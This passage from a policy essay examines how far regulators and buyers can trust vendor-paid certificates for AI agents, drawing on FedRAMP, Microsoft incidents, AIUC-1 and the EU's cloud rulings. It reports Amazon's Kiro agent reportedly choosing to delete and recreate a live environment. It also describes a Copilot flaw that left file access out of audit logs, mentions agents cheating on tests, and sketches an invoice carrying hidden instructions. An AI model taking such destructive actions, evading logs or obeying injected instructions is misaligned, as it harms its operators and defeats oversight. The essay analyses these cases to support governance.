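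Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before they start, document how they manage conflicts, explain their methods and accept outside review of their work. She also wants the standards to be affordable for smaller developers. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also calls for rules for auditors in his Federal News Network commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones.

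Both critics have a stake in the rules they propose. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and A-LIGN sells audits to technology companies. Rules on who may audit AI would probably bring both firms business and keep out some cheaper competitors. But anyone can check Desai's main point by looking for a definition of independence in the Accord, and critics who don't sell audits have similar concerns. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, published by the Brookings Institution, a think tank, Wheeler (2026) argues that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

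NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, had already recommended that federal agencies fill this gap by working with outside groups on basic guidelines for what an AI audit covers and how auditors conduct it. It expected the work to include certifying the auditors.

Even a clear definition would do little to help the retailer. The Accord covers the companies' controls on frontier models, so Google's auditor could audit those controls well without examining any agent in Google's marketplace. A regulator should not accept an Accord audit of a model as evidence about a business agent that uses it, because the audit would not cover the agent's instructions, tools or access to customer records.

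#### NIST's work on agents

NIST, the US standards agency, is working on agents more directly. In February 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry-led standards, encourage open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and fund and carry out research on agent security and identity. NIST has also asked for public comment on agents' security and on how to identify agents and authorise their actions. Separately, it is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI systems, including single agents and groups of agents.

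This work could give regulators something specific to ask for. They learn little from a certificate that only labels an agent "secure". A certificate would be much easier to check if it confirmed that the agent has its own identity, uses only the permissions someone granted it, and leaves a record of each action. But NIST's guidance is voluntary and mostly covers what to check, not who may do the checking, so Dunmore could follow a NIST guideline exactly and still earn money from every agent it approved.

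CAISI could do some testing itself. It already tests models for developers, including Microsoft and Google DeepMind, under voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* objects that CAISI concentrates on national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also objects that CAISI is not independent of industry influence, since CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. CAISI's conflict would still be milder than a vendor's, because it doesn't earn hosting fees. A developer that can withdraw from testing has some influence over CAISI, but doesn't pay it more for a pass.

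### Government cloud approval as a test case

When the US government approves cloud services for its own use, it already relies on assessments that vendors pay for. The General Services Administration runs the approval programme, FedRAMP. The vendor typically hires an accredited outside firm, which tests the service's security and writes a report. A federal agency that wants to use the service considers the report and decides whether to accept the risk. FedRAMP's staff review the documents, and other agencies can then reuse them.

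The assessor must meet rules on competence and impartiality, but the vendor chooses, pays and can replace it. Schellman and A-LIGN, the two firms that want clearer rules on independence, both do this work and so earn money from the companies they assess.

A 2022 law tells agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their own decisions, although each agency remains responsible for its own security. Agencies can therefore treat the assessment as strong evidence and inspect less themselves, but they cannot treat it as conclusive proof. If 50 agencies each worked 1,000 hours to assess the same email service, they would use 50,000 hours to learn much the same things. Sharing one assessment avoids most of that work, but if the assessment is wrong, all 50 agencies may repeat its mistake.

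#### GCC High

GCC High is a version of Microsoft's office software for government bodies and contractors that handle sensitive information. In March 2026, ProPublica reported that FedRAMP's reviewers had spent years asking Microsoft to explain how it protects data moving between its servers. In late 2024, an internal government report said that poor documentation had left reviewers with a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High that December anyway, with a warning to agencies considering it. By then, several agencies depended on the service, which made refusal much harder.

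According to ProPublica, outside assessors hired by Microsoft told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get all the information they needed from the company. Their official report was the place to raise such problems, but Microsoft was paying for it. In Gujarat, audit firms similarly reported more pollution when the plants they audited no longer paid them. An agency that reads only the formal documents would miss a private warning like the one FedRAMP received.

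Microsoft told ProPublica that it stood by its products' security, had provided comprehensive documentation throughout the review, and had fixed problems where possible. GSA said FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to decide for themselves whether a cloud service is secure enough, not to make that decision for them.

GSA's reply fits the law, which leaves the final decision to agencies. It is less convincing for GCC High, because the reviewers complained that they did not have enough information. A small agency is unlikely to get from Microsoft what FedRAMP's specialists could not get in several years. The agency can refuse to use the service, but a warning does little to help it decide whether to refuse.

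ProPublica's reporting doesn't show that GCC High is insecure, or that payment caused the assessors to approve something they would otherwise have rejected. The complexity of Microsoft's cloud, which was built on much older software, could explain part of the delay. The case also differs from a vendor certificate because Microsoft was the company under review and the government made the decision. But if a vendor certified its own agents, there wouldn't even be outside reviewers like those who noticed the missing documents.

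A regulator that waits until thousands of businesses depend on an agent will find it as hard to refuse approval as FedRAMP did with GCC High. It could avoid some of this pressure by approving the agent temporarily for a small number of users and letting the approval expire if the developer or vendor doesn't supply the missing evidence.

#### An account that Microsoft left uncorrected

Regulators also depend on vendors to explain what went wrong after an incident. In 2023, hackers linked to China stole a Microsoft signing key and used it to forge credentials. They read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated the intrusion and reported in April 2024 that it was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate.

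Microsoft had said publicly in September 2023 that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure. By November, it had told the Board that it had no evidence that the crash dump had contained the key. It did not correct its public account until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to. A regulator who relied on that account could have worried about the wrong weakness for about six months, including about four after Microsoft had told the Board. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, later told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report.

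The State Department noticed the intrusion through detailed logs that Microsoft then included only with more expensive licences. Customers without those licences were less likely to notice it. Microsoft later gave more customers access to such logs at no extra cost. A regulator that relies on vendors' records of what agents do should make sure those records don't depend on which licence the customer bought.

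The Cyber Safety Review Board showed the value of an investigator who can keep asking questions. But in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members along with those of its other advisory committees. A regulator of AI agents would need its own power to demand answers and publish corrections, since it can't count on a temporary panel to do so.

### Vendors as regulatory intermediaries

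Cloud vendors can still be useful to regulators. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and co-authors argue that companies that supply computing power could act as intermediaries between AI developers and the government, partly because developers of the largest models need so much computing power. They say a cloud company could secure AI systems against theft and attack, keep records that help the government see what is happening, verify what customers say about their activities, and enforce rules by limiting a customer's access to computing.

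The practical case for relying on cloud vendors is strong. A few of them serve many developers, so a regulator can deal with a handful of firms instead of thousands. They already track who their customers are and how much computing they use for billing, and they can cut off a customer much faster than a court can. Banks have a comparable role in fighting money laundering, where they identify their customers, watch for suspicious payments and report them to the authorities.

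Heim and co-authors write mainly about the development of very large models, and their argument only partly applies to business agents. A cloud company can measure whether a customer used enough computing to train a frontier model without judging whether the model is good. But it can't determine from billing data whether a hiring agent treats older applicants fairly. The vendor's records could show that the agent rejected 80% of applicants over 50 and 40% of younger ones, but someone would still have to decide whether the difference was justified.

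The most important safeguard is therefore to have the vendor supply facts and carry out suspensions, while someone without a stake in the agent makes the judgement. The same division of work would suit an outside certifier. Dunmore could report how many applicants an agent rejected, which version it was running and when it changed, but it would not certify that the agent complied with discrimination law.

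The vendor also needs to face a penalty if it reports badly. TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 to US money-laundering charges and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said the bank had held down its spending on compliance while its business and risks grew. Dunmore would have the same temptation, since the monitoring would cost it money and could reduce its hosting income. A small penalty wouldn't remove that temptation. The US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe in 2014 of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it had promised for its privacy seals, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review.

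The Microsoft case suggests a separate duty to correct mistakes. Dunmore could have ten days to tell the regulator and everyone who received the original report that it no longer believed something it had said. The ten days should run from the day any responsible employee learned of the error, so that Dunmore could not postpone the deadline by sending the question to another committee.

Some safeguards would have to protect Dunmore's customers from Dunmore. A vendor that can suspend agents could use that power against rivals, so developers need written reasons for any suspension and a quick appeal to someone outside the company. Privacy limits are also necessary, because the regulator may need the number of rejected applicants in each age group but rarely needs everyone's CV. Dunmore shouldn't be able to read applications just because the regulator wants statistics. The rules should also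 cover every large vendor, since developers with something to hide would otherwise move to whichever one reported least.

Finally, regulators should keep inspecting some agents that a vendor has certified, even though inspecting only uncertified agents can catch more faulty ones. Suppose a regulator can inspect 100 agents a year from a market of 1,000, half of which have Dunmore's certificate. Serious faults affect 4% of the certified agents and 12% of the others. If the regulator divides its inspections equally between the two groups, it will inspect eight faulty agents on average. If it uses the certificate to inspect only uncertified agents, it will inspect 12, which is 50% more.

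But a regulator that inspected only uncertified agents would learn nothing about the certified ones. If Dunmore quietly became more lenient and the share of certified agents with serious faults rose to 16%, they would be worse than the uncertified agents, and the regulator would still not be inspecting them. It could instead reserve 20 inspections for certified agents chosen at random. While Dunmore's standards held, the regulator would reach about ten faulty agents a year instead of 12. If its inspectors recognised every fault, they would find three or more faulty agents among the 20 about 4% of the time at the original fault rate, but about 64% of the time at 16%. Finding three would therefore be a good reason to stop giving Dunmore's certificates any credit until Dunmore explained the faults.

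## Whether buyers can rely on a vendor's certificate

A regulator that doubts Dunmore's certificates can send inspectors to re-test the agents, but most buyers can't. It isn't practical for the retailer to run an agent through 3,000 test tasks before signing a contract, so it has to decide how much weight to give the certificate.

### What a buyer learns from a badge

Suppose 100 developers apply to Dunmore, ten of them have seriously faulty agents, and Dunmore approves 98. Even if both of the agents it rejects are faulty, eight of the 98 certified agents are faulty too. The badge lowers the chance that an agent is faulty only from 10% to 8.2%, and better reviewers couldn't improve on that without rejecting more agents. If *f* is the faulty share of applicants and *r* is the share the certifier rejects, then

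> faulty share of certified agents ≥ (f − r) / (1 − r)

A certifier that rejected 8% of these applicants could at best reduce the faulty share to 2.2%.

This limit assumes that agents don't change during the review. Microsoft's analysts ask developers to revise weak evidence, and some developers may fix real faults in their agents as they do so. A programme that nearly everyone eventually passes may therefore still improve some agents. Buyers would learn more from the share of developers that pass at the first attempt, and from what the others had to change.

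A high pass rate can also mean that weak developers expect to fail and don't apply. TRUSTe's privacy seal, by contrast, attracted untrustworthy websites even though TRUSTe rejected some applicants. Buyers therefore also need to know how certified agents compare with uncertified ones. Microsoft does not appear to publish a pass rate for its certification, but a buyer can ask the developer how many attempts it needed to pass and what it fixed.

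When almost every agent in a marketplace has a badge, the badge doesn't help buyers choose among the agents that have it, but a missing badge can still be a useful warning. If all 100 developers applied to Dunmore and it correctly rejected two faulty agents, the retailer should avoid those two.

### What vendors promise in their contracts

Microsoft's standard contract terms are much less reassuring than the statement it once had developers print beside its certification logo. The terms make customers responsible for any non-Microsoft product they use with Microsoft's online services, and Microsoft accepts no liability for those products. AWS has long warned in its customer agreement that customers use other companies' software at their own risk because AWS may not have tested it. A retailer that buys an agent through a vendor's marketplace usually contracts with the developer, even if the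 vendor sends the bill.

Vendors accept more responsibility for their own products, but they limit how much they will pay. Both companies' standard terms generally cap compensation at what the customer paid for the product in the previous 12 months, and exclude lost profits. The retailer pays $36,000 a year for Agent 365, and its agent's wrong refunds, at $24,000 a month, would exceed that in about six weeks. To receive any compensation, the retailer would have to show that the fault was in Agent 365 rather than in the retailer's own refund rule. A claim based on the agent's certificate alone would be even harder, because the retailer pays Microsoft nothing for it.

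The large vendors do promise to defend customers against some copyright claims over what the vendors' own AI products generate. That promise is valuable to a company that publishes AI-written text, but it wouldn't cover a payment to the wrong person.

Courts sometimes hold certifiers responsible. In 1969, a California appeals court allowed a shopper who had slipped in new shoes bearing the *Good Housekeeping* seal to sue the magazine's publisher, Hearst, for negligent misrepresentation. The shoes were advertised in the magazine, so Hearst too earned money from a company it endorsed. The shopper had signed no contract, and a business that has signed one full of disclaimers would probably find such a claim harder to win.

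A certificate is more useful to the retailer if it is written into the contract with the developer. The developer could agree to keep the certificate, report its loss within two days, and pay for wrong refunds up to, say, $100,000. A developer might reasonably refuse to pay for errors in a rule that the retailer wrote. If it also refuses to pay when the agent breaks a correct rule, that suggests it lacks confidence in its product.

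### When the vendor controls the information

Buyers depend on the vendor both to approve an agent and to report faults after they deploy it. Microsoft and Amazon have each had an incident in which the vendor of the AI tool also had most of the information about what went wrong.

#### The missing Copilot records

In July 2025, Zack Korman of the security firm Pistachio found that Microsoft 365 Copilot could summarise a file without the access appearing in the audit log. A user only had to ask Copilot not to include a link to the file. An employee about to join a competitor could have read confidential documents this way without leaving the usual record.

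In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, Korman says he reported the flaw on July 4. By July 10 Copilot's behaviour had changed, although Microsoft's website still listed the report as one the company was trying to reproduce. Microsoft later told him it would complete the fix on August 17 and he could publish from the next day. On August 14 it told him it did not plan to disclose the flaw. Korman adds that another researcher, Michael Bargury of Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

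Microsoft wrote that it issues a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw, when customers have to act to stay protected. It would install this fix automatically, so customers had nothing to do. Microsoft also said it would not issue a CVE because it had rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical".

Microsoft's reason makes sense for the software but not for the old logs. A company that had used its June log to clear a departing employee of copying files might have wanted to check again. Hospitals and other regulated businesses may also have to show who opened which records, and they couldn't learn from an automatic update in August what was missing from earlier months.

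The number of affected logs is less clear. Korman found the gap by accident while testing a Pistachio product, so he concluded that any company using Copilot probably had an incomplete log. But he had no count, and Pistachio sells tools that monitor employees' behaviour, so it may have benefited from the publicity. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault a little more narrowly, as missing content in audit records for files stored in SharePoint Online, Microsoft's document service. Even so, Microsoft confirmed the flaw by fixing it and rating it important.

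#### Kiro and the AWS outage

The second case concerns Kiro, an AI coding agent that Amazon uses and sells. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro had contributed to a 13-hour interruption of an AWS system in December 2025. According to GeekWire, the newspaper's four sources said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable".

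In a published rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted AWS about it. Amazon also said it had introduced new safeguards, including mandatory review by a colleague before anyone gets access to live systems.

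The two sides also disagreed about the second outage. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The accounts of the December outage conflict less than Amazon's tone suggests. Someone could have given Kiro too much access, and Kiro could then have made a bad decision with it. In its statement, Amazon does not address whether Kiro chose to delete the environment. Gizmodo quotes the company's earlier comment that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". A person with the same access could have done the same damage, but a buyer would still want to know how often the agent makes a choice like that.

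AWS's own advice on agents supports this reading. Neha Rungta's rule is that an agent should pick its plan but not its permissions, which implies that agents will sometimes pick bad plans. If a vendor records every such incident as a user's mistake, its agents will appear almost faultless. A buyer should therefore ask what the agent did and what access it had, and treat the vendor's judgement about the cause as a separate question.

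### Certificates from other companies

A certifier that earns nothing from running agents avoids the vendor's main conflict of interest. One example is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched AIUC-1, a certificate specifically for AI agents, in 2025 and planned from the start to combine certification, audits and insurance. Fortune (2025) reported that AIUC had raised $15 million from investors including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, which links AIUC to a company whose models run many of the agents it might assess.

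The most useful independent account is *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls, some of which cover risks that older security certificates leave out, such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An outside audit firm collects evidence and writes the report each year. AIUC tests the agent, repeats the technical tests every quarter, and issues the certificate. Schellman, the first audit firm AIUC approved, says the process involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents.

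Quarterly tests could greatly reduce the retailer's wrong refunds. If a model update at a random point in the year began causing the 600 wrong refunds a month, the error would last an average of six months before the next annual test and produce 3,600 wrong refunds. With quarterly tests that included gift orders, it would last an average of six weeks and produce 900.

#### AIUC's own conflicts

AIUC writes the standard, approves the auditors, tests the agents, awards the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Korman, who reported the Copilot flaw, has argued that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. Before testing an applicant's agent, AIUC's staff also help the company find and fix gaps in its policies and technical safeguards, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. This resembles the consultancy that ISO's certification standard forbids.

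AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused claims. This would be a good answer if AIUC paid the claims, but Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that a partner insurer issues the policies and AIUC earns a commission, part of which depends on results. (Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it may compete with AIUC for some work.) If the insurer collected $1 million in premiums and paid AIUC a 15% commission, plus another 5% if claims stayed low, a $2 million claim would cost the insurer $2 million and AIUC only $50,000.

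AIUC also lets developers choose their auditor. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so developers can decide which product, tools and data the certificate covers. They may be able to meet some of the safety and social-impact controls with documents alone. Zeltser advises buyers to ask exactly which versions the audit covered and to request the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

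CFO Dive reported that KPMG obtained AIUC-1 certification for an internal agent that interviews its staff about their expertise. KPMG executive Aisha Tahirkheli said the certificate was "evidence of rigor" but did not make the firm immune from risk.

#### SOC 2 and the accountants

Many software buyers already ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a company's controls over security and, if the company chooses, matters such as confidentiality and privacy. The American Institute of CPAs, the professional body for US accountants, sets the criteria. Buyers can learn little from a SOC 2 report about how an agent behaves.

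In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs SOC 2 with AIUC-1. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The accountants contribute professional rules and an established type of report, and AIUC contributes tests of the agent itself. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA is also proposing changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until mid-January.

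Independence is limited in this market because the company under review still chooses and pays the accounting firm. The accountants' own magazine has warned that promises of "fast and easy" reports threaten SOC's credibility. AIUC would also keep its interest in insurance. Still, neither the AICPA nor AIUC loses hosting fees when an agent fails. An AIUC-1 certificate is probably better evidence about an agent's behaviour than a badge from Dunmore, as long as the certificate covers the version the retailer is buying.

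LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes making insurance compulsory instead of letting AI developers choose and pay their certifiers. An insurer loses money on claims if it is too lenient, and loses customers if it is too strict. The premium would also give buyers more information than a certificate. An insurer that charged $20,000 a year to cover a possible $1 million loss would probably put the yearly chance of that loss below 2%. New insurers with little past data could still misjudge the risk, and one large failure in a widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once.

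#### Public tests

A buyer can also look at tests that the developer was not asked to pay for. For example, the security company Gray Swan publishes comparisons of how different AI models behave in its tests. If such a test found that agents based on one model cheated on 1% of tasks and agents based on another cheated on 60%, the buyer would have good reason to ask which model a developer's agent uses.

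Gray Swan sells AI security, and alarming results could bring it customers, so it has a reason to choose difficult scenarios. But that choice would not easily explain a 60-fold difference between two models. The bigger limitation is that the tests don't include the buyer's own instructions, tools or permissions. The retailer could use the tests to rule out a model that often cheats, but not to find out whether an agent will pay the right customer.

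### How certification can tie buyers to a platform

Certification can also favour a vendor's own platform even if the individual reviews are unbiased. Microsoft's tool for gathering evidence works only on Azure, which gives developers who want the badge a reason to choose Azure. Microsoft may have an innocent reason for the restriction, since it can read its own systems' settings more easily than a competitor's.

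The price of supervision can have a similar effect. Microsoft includes logs of Copilot's activity in its standard audit service but charges by use for logs of non-Microsoft AI applications, which it keeps for 180 days. If the retailer's security team insists on logs for every agent, an outside developer's agent costs more to approve than Copilot. The difference may be small, because logs are cheap, and Microsoft can recover the cost of Copilot's logs through the Copilot licence.

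The larger cost may come when the buyer wants to leave. Suppose the retailer runs 20 agents at Dunmore, and Dunmore's certificates are valid only on its own runtime. If a new review cost $15,000 per agent, moving to a competitor would cost $300,000, plus the cost of rewriting rules and connections. If the competitor charged $5,000 a month less, the retailer would need five years to recover the $300,000. A certificate from an outside body could stay valid after the move, although someone would still have to check the new hosting arrangements.

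Even staff at a cloud vendor advise buyers to keep some independence. Fadahunsi and Podebrad (2026), who both work for Google, argue in *AI Agent Governance* that a company should keep its main list of agents separate from any single vendor's inventory and write rules that aren't tied to one cloud. They also recommend Google products for building the list and enforcing the rules, but their advice to stay independent is sound, because a company that keeps its own list, rules and copies of its logs loses less if it switches vendors.

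#### The EU's cases against AWS and Azure

The European Commission has decided that dependence on AWS and Azure is serious enough to regulate. On December 8, 2026, it named both as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits the conduct of large platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. They are the first cloud services named as gatekeepers. The companies have six months to comply, until early June 2027, according to *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*.

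The European Commission found that proprietary technical features make it difficult for businesses to switch from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud service, and that large investments in AI are strengthening the companies' position. It had announced its preliminary view in June in *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026), which described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud. Amazon objected at the time that the status could discourage investment and innovation in Europe, IT Pro reported.

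The Commission designated AWS and Azure after a market investigation, although neither met the DMA's usual numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly end users in the EU. Kirkwood (2026), in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, explains that the companies will have to let users switch between software services offered through their clouds, and give users continuous, real-time access to data they want to move. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. But few of the DMA's other rules were written with cloud computing in mind, and a third investigation, into whether the law suits the cloud market, is still open. Google Cloud was not part of these cases.

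The decision should help the retailer take its data elsewhere, perhaps including its agents' logs. It doesn't stop AWS or Microsoft from certifying agents they host, and it doesn't require a competitor to accept their certificates. A separate EU rule on switching fees takes effect in January 2027. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out, however, that fees are only one part of a move. In the Dunmore example, the retailer would still have to pay $300,000 for new reviews.

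### Two purchase decisions

How much this matters depends on what the agent can do. Fadahunsi and Podebrad recommend ranking agents by their authority to disclose information or carry out transactions, rather than by how much data they can read. The retailer is considering two agents with very different levels of authority. The figures below are illustrative.

#### An agent that schedules meetings

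The first agent reads the calendars of the retailer's 200 staff and books internal meetings. It can't open files or write to anyone outside the company. After its own cost, it saves $24,000 a year in staff time, but it also makes 20 wrong bookings a month, which waste $7,200 a year at $30 each.

The main remaining danger is theft of the calendar data, which would cost the retailer $50,000. A security and privacy certificate such as Microsoft's is relevant to that danger. The agent is worth $16,300 a year if the certificate is accurate and the chance of theft is 1% a year, and still worth $11,800 if the certificate is worthless and the chance is 10%. Refusing the agent would be better only if the retailer expected a theft more often than about once every three years.

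The retailer can accept the vendor's certificate despite the conflict of interest. An outside test at $10,000 would cost more than it could plausibly save. The retailer would learn more about wrong bookings from a two-week trial with ten employees than from any certificate. It should reconsider if someone later proposes to let the agent email customers, because the original decision depended on the agent's narrow permissions.

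#### An agent that pays suppliers

The second agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month, worth $2 million in total, and saves the retailer $180,000 a year. In the worst case, a criminal sends an invoice with hidden instructions and the agent pays out $1 million before anyone notices. The purchase makes sense only if the chance of this is below 18% a year. The retailer's estimate without the certificate is 20%, so here the certificate could change its decision, but it doesn't know whether to lower that estimate to 5% or only to 19%.

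The retailer could look for a stronger certificate, such as AIUC-1. BlackLine, which sells software for companies' finance departments, announced in November 2026 that it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn AIUC-1 (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). The retailer should ask any developer with such a certificate for the scope of the audit and the latest quarterly results, and disregard a certificate that doesn't state the version or tools it covers.

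The retailer can also limit how much money the agent can lose. Suppose 900 of the invoices are for less than $5,000 and average $500. The agent may pay these without approval, up to a total of $30,000 a day. A person approves the other 100 and calls any supplier whose bank details have changed. Someone also compares the bank statement with the invoices each morning, so an error lasts two days at most and costs no more than $60,000. This work takes about 22 hours a month, or about $10,500 a year at $40 an hour.

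| Yearly chance of a serious failure | Value of the agent without limits | Value of the agent with limits |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $130,000 | $166,500 |
| 20% | −$20,000 | $157,500 |
| 40% | −$220,000 | $145,500 |

Without limits, the difference between a 5% agent and a 20% agent is worth $150,000 a year to the retailer, which has to trust a certificate to tell them apart. Limits reduce that difference to $9,000. The retailer should buy the agent in all three cases, even if it learns nothing from the certificate.

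The table applies only if the limits work and the people approving large payments check them carefully. Staff who approve 100 correct invoices a month may stop reading them, which is one reason to telephone suppliers about new bank details. The retailer should set the limits at its bank, if the bank offers this, as well as in the vendor's gateway. The bank earns nothing from hosting the agent, and its limits would still apply if someone at the vendor misconfigured the agent's access. The retailer can test the limits by giving the agent an invoice for $5,001 before the agent pays a real supplier.
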